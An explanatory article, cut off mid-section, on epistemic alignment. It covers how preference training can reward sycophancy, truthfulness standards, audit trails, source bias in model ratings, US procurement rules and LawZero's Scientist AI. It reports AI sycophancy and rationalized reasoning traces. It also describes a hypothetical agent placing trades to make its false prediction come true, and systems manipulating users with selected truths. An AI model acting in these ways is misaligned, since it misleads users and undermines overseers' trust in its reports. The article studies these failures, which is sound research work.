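# Epistemic alignment: aligning AI systems with truth and making their beliefs traceable and auditable

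## What is epistemic alignment, and how does it differ from giving users what they prefer?

Epistemic alignment is the proposal that AI systems should be aligned with what is true and well supported by evidence, not only with what their users prefer. "Epistemic" comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, philosophers have turned to AI because people now base beliefs on the outputs of systems that even computer scientists struggle to explain. Most versions of the proposal therefore add that people should be able to see how a system came to a belief, and to check it.

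"Alignment" means making AI systems behave as people want, and much research takes "want" to mean "prefer". *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 language-technology papers from 2022 to 2025 on making AI behaviour socially desirable. In 75 of them, alignment meant optimizing for preferences, and in 17 it meant reliability about facts and knowledge. The two aims often coincide, since someone who asks for a train time prefers the right one. They diverge when the user holds a mistaken belief, cannot check the answer, or would rather not hear "I don't know".

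### How preference training works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It produces sentences by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way of turning such a program into an assistant. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous and varied collection. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on selected instructions paired with suitable responses. Then, in preference training, raters see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the model towards the kind of responses the raters chose. Some developers add a stage that rewards answers a computer can verify.

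The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out its mathematics. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

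P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of them, and a lead of two points wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In the idealized case, the trained model gives a response y the probability

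π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Truth affects these formulas only through the raters, to the extent that they prefer true answers and can recognize them. Shapira and colleagues derive how training changes a model's responses to a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Under light training pressure, agreement with the false belief becomes more common if the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones, and less common if it gives them a lower one. The shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree, so a model that almost never agrees at the start changes little.

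Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. They added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses received the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, while the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts. The scores also predicted behaviour when the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Larger samples made agreement more frequent where the reward model had favoured it, and rarer where the model had favoured correction.

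### Sycophancy, and how much of it comes from raters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell its user what the user wants to hear. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers, at Meta, generated 3,298 messages designed to draw out such agreement and tested 14 models on them, the latest from the GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 generation. With no other context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% in the best model to 47.88% in the worst. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by about seven percentage points on average. These rates don't measure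 how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the messages were written to provoke it, but they do show that a widely used assistant can score close to zero on such a test.

The same study looked for the cause in three public collections of raters' choices. For each collection, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in crowdworker judgments collected by Anthropic, 8.6 in votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which was gathered across five countries to capture diverse values. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Where users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response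 by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. How much raters prefer flattery therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

Raters also reward accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the Anthropic collection on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choice with the others held equal. Responses were more likely to win if they matched the user's beliefs, and also if they were truthful. In another experiment, crowdworkers without fact-checking tools saw two responses to a person who had stated a misconception, a persuasive one that agreed and one that corrected the error and explained it. They mostly chose the correction,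 but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. So preference and truth conflict only partly, and the conflict is worst where raters cannot tell what is true.

Preference training may not even be the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, on each of three benchmarks. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. However, Yang and colleagues point out that larger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning material, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so raters' preferences could have influenced the small models indirectly.

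Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) find in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that sycophancy includes two behaviours with different origins. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B"). Every model they tested does this straight after pre-training, and already gives more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is dropping a stated answer when the user objects, which is largely absent after pre-training but appears in every model that has had later training. Better rating data would therefore help with only part of the problem, because a model can learn to defer from ordinary human text.

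Developers who judge their models by user satisfaction also have a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy. In experiments on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

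### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration, truth-seeking and truth-tracking

Writers on this subject name several qualities of good behaviour towards the truth, and a model can have one without another.

A model is truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. An honest model will still assert falsehoods if its beliefs are mistaken, and a dishonest one may assert something true by accident.

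Truth-seeking is different again. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, illustrates it with an imaginary Latin-speaking model in the year 1543. Copernicus has just published, and a user asks whether he is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible replies, each with the private reasoning behind it:

- The model reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct, but that the user is a clergyman and would be angry to hear so. It answers that heliocentrism is false. This is dishonest.
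- The model reasons that heliocentrism contradicts the Pope and must therefore be false, and it answers accordingly. This is honest, since the answer matches the belief, but the model has done nothing to test the belief.
- The model reasons that astronomical observations are a better guide than the Pope, and that the theory fits past observations but has yet to prove itself on new ones. It answers that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts. This is honest and truth-seeking.

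The model had learned the Church's position from its training text, and the post defines truth-seeking as the ability to challenge such beliefs through reasoning. The post acknowledges that this definition does not settle when a model should do so, and a model that re-examined every question would be of little use. The dishonest reply and the merely honest one end with the same words, "Heliocentrism is false", so a reader who saw only the answer could not tell which was which.

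A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives many claims a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.7, and about 70% of them turn out true, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration describes a whole set of answers and guarantees little about any one of them. A model that gave "yes" a 50% probability on every yes-or-no question would be perfectly calibrated on a test where half the answers were yes, but its answers wouldn't help users work out which half.

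Calibration also doesn't guarantee that users learn how confident the model is. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence in each and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", with no sign of doubt. A user who believes every answer ends up with 15 false beliefs and no hint as to which they are.

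Truth-tracking goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) asked what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. His answer uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had things been otherwise. A person knows that p when:

1. p is true;
2. the person believes that p;
3. if p were false, the person would not believe it;
4. if p were true in somewhat different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

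Suppose the Church had endorsed heliocentrism in 1543 for doctrinal reasons. The Latin model would then have held a true belief and reported it honestly. It would still have failed the third condition, because its belief came from doctrine, which would have been the same even if the Earth stood still.

Nozick saw that the conditions needed refining. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows it, even if her family would have lied to her had he been ill and she would have believed them. Nozick therefore held the method of belief fixed. If the boy had been ill, she would not have concluded that he was well by looking at him. This refinement suits language models because they can reach the same answer in different ways. A model can track today's temperature by reading a live thermometer but not by guessing from last year's text, even if the guess is right. Mathematics is harder to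 handle because nobody can say what would follow if a theorem were false, so there the account has to rely on the fourth condition.

### Three published meanings of the phrase

At least three groups of writers have used "epistemic alignment", or something very close to it, for different things.

For Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, it concerns the delivery of knowledge. A medical researcher wants recent peer-reviewed sources and a policy analyst wants a balanced set of viewpoints, yet chat interfaces give them no structured way to ask for these things and no means of verifying that the system complied. Clark and colleagues describe each user by an epistemic profile with three parts:

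- a number from 0 to 1 for the trade-off between error and ignorance, where 0 means avoiding false information above all and 1 means covering as much as possible;
- a ranking, possibly incomplete, of the ways in which the system might present its answer;
- a list of yes-or-no choices about aids to judgment, such as citations.

The system has a delivery profile of the same form. The system is misaligned when the distance between the user's profile and its own exceeds a threshold, d(E_u, E_s) > θ. The definition doesn't specify how to compute a distance between profiles made of such different parts, or where to set the threshold.

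This is a kind of preference alignment, because the target is the user's profile and no term in the inequality refers to the truth of what the system delivers. A user who ranks flattering presentations highest and wants no citations would be at distance zero from a system that flatters without citing anything. Clark and colleagues warn that serving preferences at the expense of all else may lead to sycophancy, and they list minimizing sycophancy among their ten challenges, but the formal definition does not include that safeguard. Their account does add a distinction between preferring a conclusion and preferring a standard of evidence. A system can give a user short answers or long ones, three sources or thirty, without misstating the facts.

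DeVilling puts the target elsewhere. On his account a model is epistemically aligned when the force of its assertions is in proportion to its warrant, that is, to the evidence and reasoning that entitle it to make them. He expresses the idea as a Confidence-Evidence Ratio:

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

The numerator is the expected confidence of the wording, judged by its hedges and qualifiers, and the denominator is the expected strength of the evidence behind it. A value near 1 means the wording fits the evidence. A value far above 1 means a confident claim on weak evidence, and one far below 1 means needless hedging. The unhedged trivia answers would score too high even though the model that gave them is perfectly calibrated.

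Nobody can yet measure the ratio satisfactorily, and DeVilling calls it "regulative, not immediately deployable". Each proxy for evidence has a flaw. The probability a model assigns to a sentence reflects how well the sentence fits the training text, which may repeat a popular error. Overlap with retrieved documents is unreliable if the documents are, and counting citations may reward wordy answers. A ratio of 1 is also meaningful only if both quantities are on the same scale, and a count of hedges and a score for evidence have no obvious unit in common.

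DeVilling's explanation for overconfidence is weaker than his definition. He argues that raters reward confident fluency and punish admissions of ignorance, so RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". His paper is conceptual and does not measure this, and the claim is too strong as a general statement, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters favour truthful responses, other things being equal. His definition does not depend on this explanation, because it would be useful for models to assert claims as confidently as is warranted, whatever caused their overconfidence.

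The third usage comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge (2026) examines how well the objective that scientists build into a system they train for research fits the aim of that research. He distinguishes values that science pursues for their own sake from values that matter as means to those ends, such as simplicity or predictive accuracy. His candidates for the first kind are truth, knowledge and understanding, and the research context determines which of them has priority.

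Beisbart's leading example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and he reports that a high fraction are highly accurate. But biologists who study protein folding also want to know which forces determine the final shape and how the protein reaches it so fast. AlphaFold2 predicts only the shape. Its loss function, the quantity that training reduces, mainly penalizes distances between the predicted and actual positions of atoms, and no term in it rewards a correct account of the mechanism.

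Boge calls this level one misalignment, in which researchers knowingly set aside the final aim, here understanding, and train for something that usually serves it. He does not find it alarming. The predictions are valuable knowledge, and AlphaFold2 does solve the narrower problem of predicting structure. It may also have learned something about mechanism. Two researchers gave it a single sequence and decoy structures, some close to the real protein and some far from it, and found that its confidence closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, which is lowest around the protein's natural shape.

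Level two misalignment is the kind that worries him, because nobody notices that the objective doesn't match the aim. Particle physicists hoped to discover unknown phenomena with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on familiar images, so that a bad reconstruction should signal something new. The early results looked promising. Then a team swapped the two kinds of simulated data, training on the images that had served as anomalies and testing on those that had served as normal, and the detector stopped working. The original anomalies had been more complex images. Because the loss function rewarded accurate reconstruction of bright pixels, the network had been detecting complexity rather than novelty, and its apparent success had hidden this.

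Epistemic alignment in Boge's sense differs from truthfulness. Even if every structure AlphaFold2 predicts were correct, the system would still be misaligned with a project that aims at understanding.

From here on, epistemic alignment means making an AI system's beliefs and assertions accountable to truth and evidence. This extends DeVilling's definition, which covers only assertions, to include beliefs. A belief here is a state of the model that functions as its view of whether a claim is true. The word does not imply consciousness. People disagree about whether models have such states, what rules should govern them, and who would decide what counts as true.

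### The claim, the stated reasons and the actual causes

In an audit, someone other than the system examines whether claims about the system are correct. An auditor who wants to know whether an answer meets the standard of truth and evidence has three separate things to examine. Suppose a user asks a model a multiple-choice question about a drug and adds, "I think the answer is B." The model answers B and gives a paragraph of pharmacology in support.

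The claim is that B is correct, and the auditor can check it against a reference work without knowing anything about the model. The stated reasons are the sentences in the paragraph. Checking whether they are true and whether they support B requires knowledge of pharmacology, but no access to the model's workings. The actual causes are whatever in the prompt, the training and the internal computation led the model to produce B, and the auditor can't identify them from knowledge of pharmacology.

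Yao and colleagues test for one such cause by running the same question with and without the user's suggestion and comparing the probability the model gives each option. The difference shows how much the suggestion affected the model, even when the effect was too small to change the answer. If C was the most probable option until the user mentioned B, then the suggestion changed the answer, whether or not the paragraph of pharmacology mentions it.

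The three checks can give different results. B may be correct and the pharmacology sound, even though the model would have argued just as fluently for C if the user had guessed C. In that case the model is not tracking the truth, and an auditor who looked up the drug and read the argument carefully would miss the failure.

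## What rules for forming beliefs have been proposed, and who would decide what counts as true?

Some proposed rules apply only to what an AI system asserts, while others require it to show its reasons or govern how it weighs evidence. Rules about assertions are the easiest to check, but someone has to decide what is true. Rules about reasoning require fewer such decisions but are harder for outsiders to check.

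### Judging what a system asserts

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) considered what standard society should apply to language models more persuasive than those of the time. They preferred a rule of truthfulness to one of honesty, partly because an outsider can check truthfulness without settling what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. A rule of honesty also has a loophole, because a system rewarded in training both for honesty and for saying something false can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

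No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed rule is to avoid negligent ones. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of that time could have recognized this. Judges would consider what information the system had, but not why it made the statement. They would compare the system with AI systems in general, because otherwise a company could excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak model.

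In one version of the procedure, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. A set of reference AI systems also scores the statement, which counts as negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose a sales chatbot says that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one band. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.2 from the evaluators and 0.3 from the reference systems would make the statement negligent. If only a later laboratory test had revealed the flaw, the reference systems might have given the statement 0.8, and the chatbot would have been wrong but not negligent.

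Another difficulty with scoring a whole system is that in a simple average, a few half-truths count as much as one complete falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each claim by (1 − accuracy)^a. If a is 1, two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 weigh as much as one complete falsehood, and if a is 3, it takes eight.

A certifier would apply the standard by testing a system before release, and an adjudicator would apply it by ruling on statements that people reported afterwards. Each would catch some errors the other missed, because a certifier's test questions may not resemble real conversations and an adjudicator sees only statements that someone recorded and challenged. Either could be a company, a public agency or something decentralized like Wikipedia.

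The evaluators would penalize confident claims on questions they could not settle, but would permit hedged opinions. A system could not flatly assert that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could express that view if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it also said that almost every scientist disagrees. The rule is deliberately permissive because a mistaken consensus gets corrected only if someone can challenge it.

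The scheme depends on evaluators who understand each subject at least as well as the systems they judge. In 2021 a group of human experts could outdo AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected that to change. Evaluators would then have to penalize claims they could not verify, including true ones, or let all such claims pass. The standard also does not cover how a system reached its answer, so the model that copied its user's guess about a drug would pass because the guess happened to be right.

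### Requiring a system to show its reasons

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research respond to both problems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They suggest that once AI outperforms people in a field, evaluators should look less at whether its output is accurate and more at whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. They focus on "epistemic AI agents", systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and act on the wider information environment, such as automated scientists or journalists. They argue that such an agent deserves trust if it has competence, falsifiability and epistemic virtue.

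A competent agent knows facts and can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It can explain why a debate exists, and can recognize a firm scientific consensus despite noisy dissent. It keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, when it learns of a new pope, it also updates what it says about the Church's likely positions. It judges the reliability of other agents and checks the whole chain through which information reached it. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence in each field before anyone deploys agents widely there. The public, including experts, educators and community representatives, would help set those thresholds so that developers do not decide alone.

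Falsifiability means that an agent presents its claims in a way that lets others prove them wrong. For this it needs what Marchal and colleagues call a "justificatory audit trail", which they compare to the methods section of a scientific paper. Suppose an agent concludes that a new bus lane has cut journey times by four minutes. Its trail would have to contain:

- **The evidence.** The agent used the operator's journey times for the years before and after the lane opened, and a survey of residents.
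- **The tools and steps.** It downloaded the timings and ran a statistical comparison of the two years.
- **The criteria for vetting sources.** It accepted the operator's figures because location logs from the buses matched them, and rejected a newspaper's figure that had no stated origin.
- **The weight given to conflicting evidence.** Residents said that journeys had become slower, but the agent gave this little weight because few of them had taken the bus.
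- **The conditions under which the conclusion would fail.** If roadworks had slowed the buses in the earlier year, the lane might not explain the improvement.

The list of failure conditions is especially useful to an auditor, who can check the city's records for roadworks. The auditor can also test the agent by showing it records of major roadworks. If the agent repeats its conclusion unchanged, it did not apply the condition it stated.

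The weights are the hardest part to supply. Marchal and colleagues compare them to Shapley values, which divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. But an agent could write down sensible weights that it did not use in its computation, and the researchers acknowledge that current reasoning traces are often rationalizations like this. They propose the trail as a requirement but did not build a system that meets it. They also warn that people may ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation, so they suggest displays that let readers open the evidence behind a single claim.

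Epistemic virtue covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to revise beliefs. Marchal and colleagues define these virtues by behaviour, so an agent that reliably admits ignorance counts as humble whatever its internal states. They add truth-seeking, which they think current agents lack. An agent may search the web to verify a citation, for example, but only because training rewarded correct citations. To encourage truth-seeking, they suggest rewarding agents for checking and cross-referencing, and penalizing them for reaching a goal by misleading a person or another agent.

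### Setting rules for weighing evidence

An audit trail records how much weight an agent gave each source, but not how much it should have given. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that models already follow unstated policies for weighing sources, and that developers should replace these with an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules, open to challenge, for how a system forms and expresses beliefs.

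Loi's evidence concerns what he calls coherence bias, in which a model's expectations about what a source would say affect its rating of the argument itself. He first ran an exploratory audit of 26 conversations, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. In most of them, an automated auditor asked the model to rate a policy argument from 0 to 1, then presented the same text under the names of various politicians, think tanks and campaign groups. In one conversation, Sonnet 4 rated an argument about AI and national security 0.65 with no source attached. The rating rose to 0.78 when the argument was attributed to Germany's federal information security office and fell to 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. In eight other conversations, the ratings did not change.

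Sonnet 4's explanations were inconsistent in how they treated authors who took unexpected positions. In one conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing when the supposed author was a leading Social Democrat, and explained that the view did not fit her party's usual position. In another, it raised its rating of an argument for loosening the limit when the supposed author was Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strictness about spending. Its explanation was that the economic case must be strong if even he had changed his mind. These ratings are weak evidence about causes, however, because the model's earlier answers were usually in the conversation when it gave each new one.

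Loi then ran a larger study whose design he registered in advance. It used six fixed texts on American AI policy, Germany's borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear power, and collected each rating in a separate request. Five chat models and one specialized evaluator produced 2,976 usable ratings. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and the College Republicans, a student group:

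| Mean rating | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

Sol's ratings show a large gap between the two sources on one argument and almost none on the other. A general preference for the College Republicans would not explain this, because it would produce the same gap in both rows. Nor would a difference in the quality of the texts, because the better text would get higher ratings from both sources. Subtracting one gap from the other gives an interaction of −0.30, which measures how far the effect of the source depends on the content. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Sol each had interactions larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and the specialized evaluator stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested.

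The named source therefore affects these ratings, and the effect depends on the argument, but the study can't establish why. It had no condition without a source, so Sol may have lowered its rating of the argument for CODEPINK or raised it for the College Republicans. Expectations about the source are a plausible explanation, but familiarity or perceived expertise could also contribute. Sol's written evaluation questioned whether CODEPINK had made the national-security argument, which was a reasonable doubt about the source label but not about the quality of the argument.

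The obvious remedy would be to make models ignore sources. Loi calls this the Platonic approach and accepts it for proofs and other claims that a reader can inspect directly. Most claims that a model meets are testimony, though, and there the source is evidence. When a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, it may lose allies by doing so, which gives listeners some reason to take it seriously. Loi therefore prefers what he calls a Liberal approach, which regulates procedure and does not certify conclusions. A rule is acceptable if nobody who shares the goal of a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. From this test he derives eight principles:

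- **Transparency:** state the reasons for a judgment, including judgments about sources, without presenting them as a verified account of the computation.
- **Costly signals:** give extra weight to testimony that costs the speaker something, if the attribution is genuine and the cost is a reason for trust.
- **Responsiveness:** answer challenges with reasons.
- **Revisability:** change a policy when there are grounds to do so, but not under social pressure alone.
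- **Calibration:** neither overstate certainty nor hedge more than the evidence warrants.
- **Provenance:** say whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a retrieved document.
- **Fair representation:** describe disagreements without distorting either side.
- **Resistance to gaming:** give the same judgment when someone rewords the same question.

Loi's most practical suggestion is to separate three questions that Sonnet 4's explanations mixed together: how good the argument is, how credible its source is, and whether that source made it. A model that had answered them separately could have doubted that CODEPINK wrote the text without lowering its rating of the argument. Separating the questions also brings Loi's two approaches closer together, because he agrees that the source is irrelevant to an argument's logic.

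Loi's eight procedural principles do not remove the need for someone to decide what is true. One of them is calibration, and nobody can check whether 70% of the claims a model makes with 70% confidence are true without first deciding which ones are. The test of reasonable rejection also leaves open who belongs to the community whose objections count. Loi has not yet shown that training can instil the principles in a model, or turned them into standards that an auditor could apply.

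### What Anthropic's constitution already requires

Loi models his proposal on a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, which trains a model against a written list of principles. He says those principles govern what systems say, while his govern how they form beliefs. The longer constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 already addresses much of the same subject. Under it, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and should not tell even white lies. It should calibrate its uncertainty to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones.

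Anthropic's document gives less guidance on sources than Loi's. It advises trust in well-established tools and scepticism towards unreliable websites, but gives no procedure for judging an argument's quality separately from its source's credibility. Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them, and Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 5 was among the models whose ratings depended on the match between source and content.

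The constitution also differs from the 2021 proposal on who decides what is true. Evans and colleagues wanted outside bodies to compare statements with the facts, whereas Anthropic asks its model to weigh the evidence itself, under rules that the company writes and can revise. This lets the model keep a correct view when the authorities are wrong, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the model is right or confidently mistaken.

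### Truth is contested, so someone must choose the standard

Evans and colleagues worried that politicians would take control of any institution with the power to rule on truth. Officials might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents. Later judges might also rely on AI systems that the biased institution had certified as truthful, so the bias would outlast the people who introduced it.

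In July 2025 US President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

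The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may ask for more, such as political bias test results or features that make the model cite its sources. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

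Most of the truth-seeking principle would fit into any of the proposals above, but the memo is much vaguer about who applies it. It sets no acceptable error rate and creates no independent body to decide whether a disputed output was false, so the agency that buys a model also judges it. It also doesn't rank the two principles. A model that reports a well-supported finding that one party rejects is truth-seeking, but an official who dislikes the finding could call it partisan. Because the memo doesn't prescribe an answer on any disputed subject, the danger of capture comes from how it is enforced.

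The requirement is in force and spreading through federal purchasing. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. In a May acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies must enforce the principles when they buy language models. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has also been drafting its own contract clause on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency issued its policy on October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the policy would take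 effect on October 19 and included some changes that industry had requested. The OMB memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. In October the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance in support of both, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Defenders of truth standards can reply that most factual questions are not contested in this way, and that a standard can prohibit only blatant falsehoods and permit hedged dissent. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) accepts that a law against blatant AI falsehoods could do good if reasonable people applied it, but warns that it could be very bad if used to push political agendas. It recommends that many institutions with different political affiliations verify whether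 AI methods are trustworthy. Some of the checks it lists don't require anyone to decide what is true, such as testing whether a model contradicts itself when speaking to different audiences or becomes more evasive when a question has political implications.

This is therefore a strong objection to giving a single judge power over contracts or licences, but a much weaker one to aiming for truth. Someone still has to choose a standard, but a mistaken or partisan choice does less damage when several independent bodies each choose their own standard and publish their reasons.

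### Users have legitimate preferences

Another objection is that people are entitled to decide what they hear. A patient may not want a prognosis, and someone who wants a quick answer may resent a lesson in critical thinking. A standard that only forbids falsehoods can accommodate most such preferences. The patient and the hurried reader care about what is discussed and at what length, and neither is asking the system to misstate the facts. Under the rules that Evans and colleagues propose, a system can almost always decline to answer, so it can keep a secret or spare someone's feelings without lying. It can also tell stories if it makes clear that they are fiction. For work that requires deceiving someone, such as undercover policing, they suggest narrow exceptions under outside supervision.

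The objection is more serious for the wider aims of Marchal and colleagues, who want agents to protect people's long-term ability to think for themselves. In their example, when a user has written some notes, an agent might ask what the user thinks of the structure instead of immediately offering to turn the notes into a finished essay, if the user wants that kind of help. Without that condition, the agent would be overriding a competent adult's choice about how to spend their time.

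Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They consider a user who wants a thorough, non-judgmental account of the flat-Earth theory. A full account would satisfy the user but might lend the theory credibility. They suggest that models supply the scientific context by default and leave the user in control, with firm limits only for content such as incitement to violence or an immediate danger to public health. They also imagine a market in which people choose between models with different epistemic policies. Some people would surely choose a model that flatters them, so the market would need independent tests and clear labels. People could still choose how demanding their model is, but a minimum standard of truthfulness would prevent them from buying one that deceives other people on their behalf.

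### A system can believe truly and still pursue bad ends

Accurate beliefs help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a well-informed swindler is more dangerous than a confused one. Evans and colleagues therefore treat truthfulness as a separate research problem from alignment, which they define as building systems that are motivated to help people achieve their goals. The narrow standard of truthfulness they propose would still allow a system to mislead people with carefully selected truths.

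They reply that truthfulness would make other faults easier to find. A user who suspected manipulation could ask, "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", or ask whether a day's independent research would change the user's mind. They call this truthfulness amplification, because a little reliable truthfulness lets people extract more. It works best when someone can check the answers. A manipulative system would have the most reason to answer falsely when asked about its own motives, and evaluators who couldn't inspect its internal workings would have only indirect evidence that the answer was false.

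Rewarding a system for accuracy could itself lead to harm. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that makes a false market prediction and then places trades that make it come true. The agent would score well if it were judged only on accuracy. A truth standard therefore needs to limit what a system does as well as what it says, unless developers can train a predictor that has no goals.

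## Can a model be trained to predict what is true rather than what people say?

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build a predictor that has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its design, called Scientist AI, is the most developed technical proposal for training a model towards truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account. They object to both main stages of ordinary training. A model that learns to predict human text may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge, and RLHF then rewards it for the effect its answers have on raters. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural network and largely the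 same text, but present the text differently and train towards a different objective.

### Recording who said what

Much of what people write is false, so the design starts by rewriting it as records that are true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, though it is true that he wrote it. LawZero calls the rewriting contextualization. It turns Ptolemy's sentence into a "communication act", a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date. A small share of the data is instead written as factual statements, a form reserved for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven results. Everything else becomes a communication act, including greetings, opinions and scientific theories. The Latin-speaking model of 1543 would have received the Church's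 position only as a record of what the Church taught.

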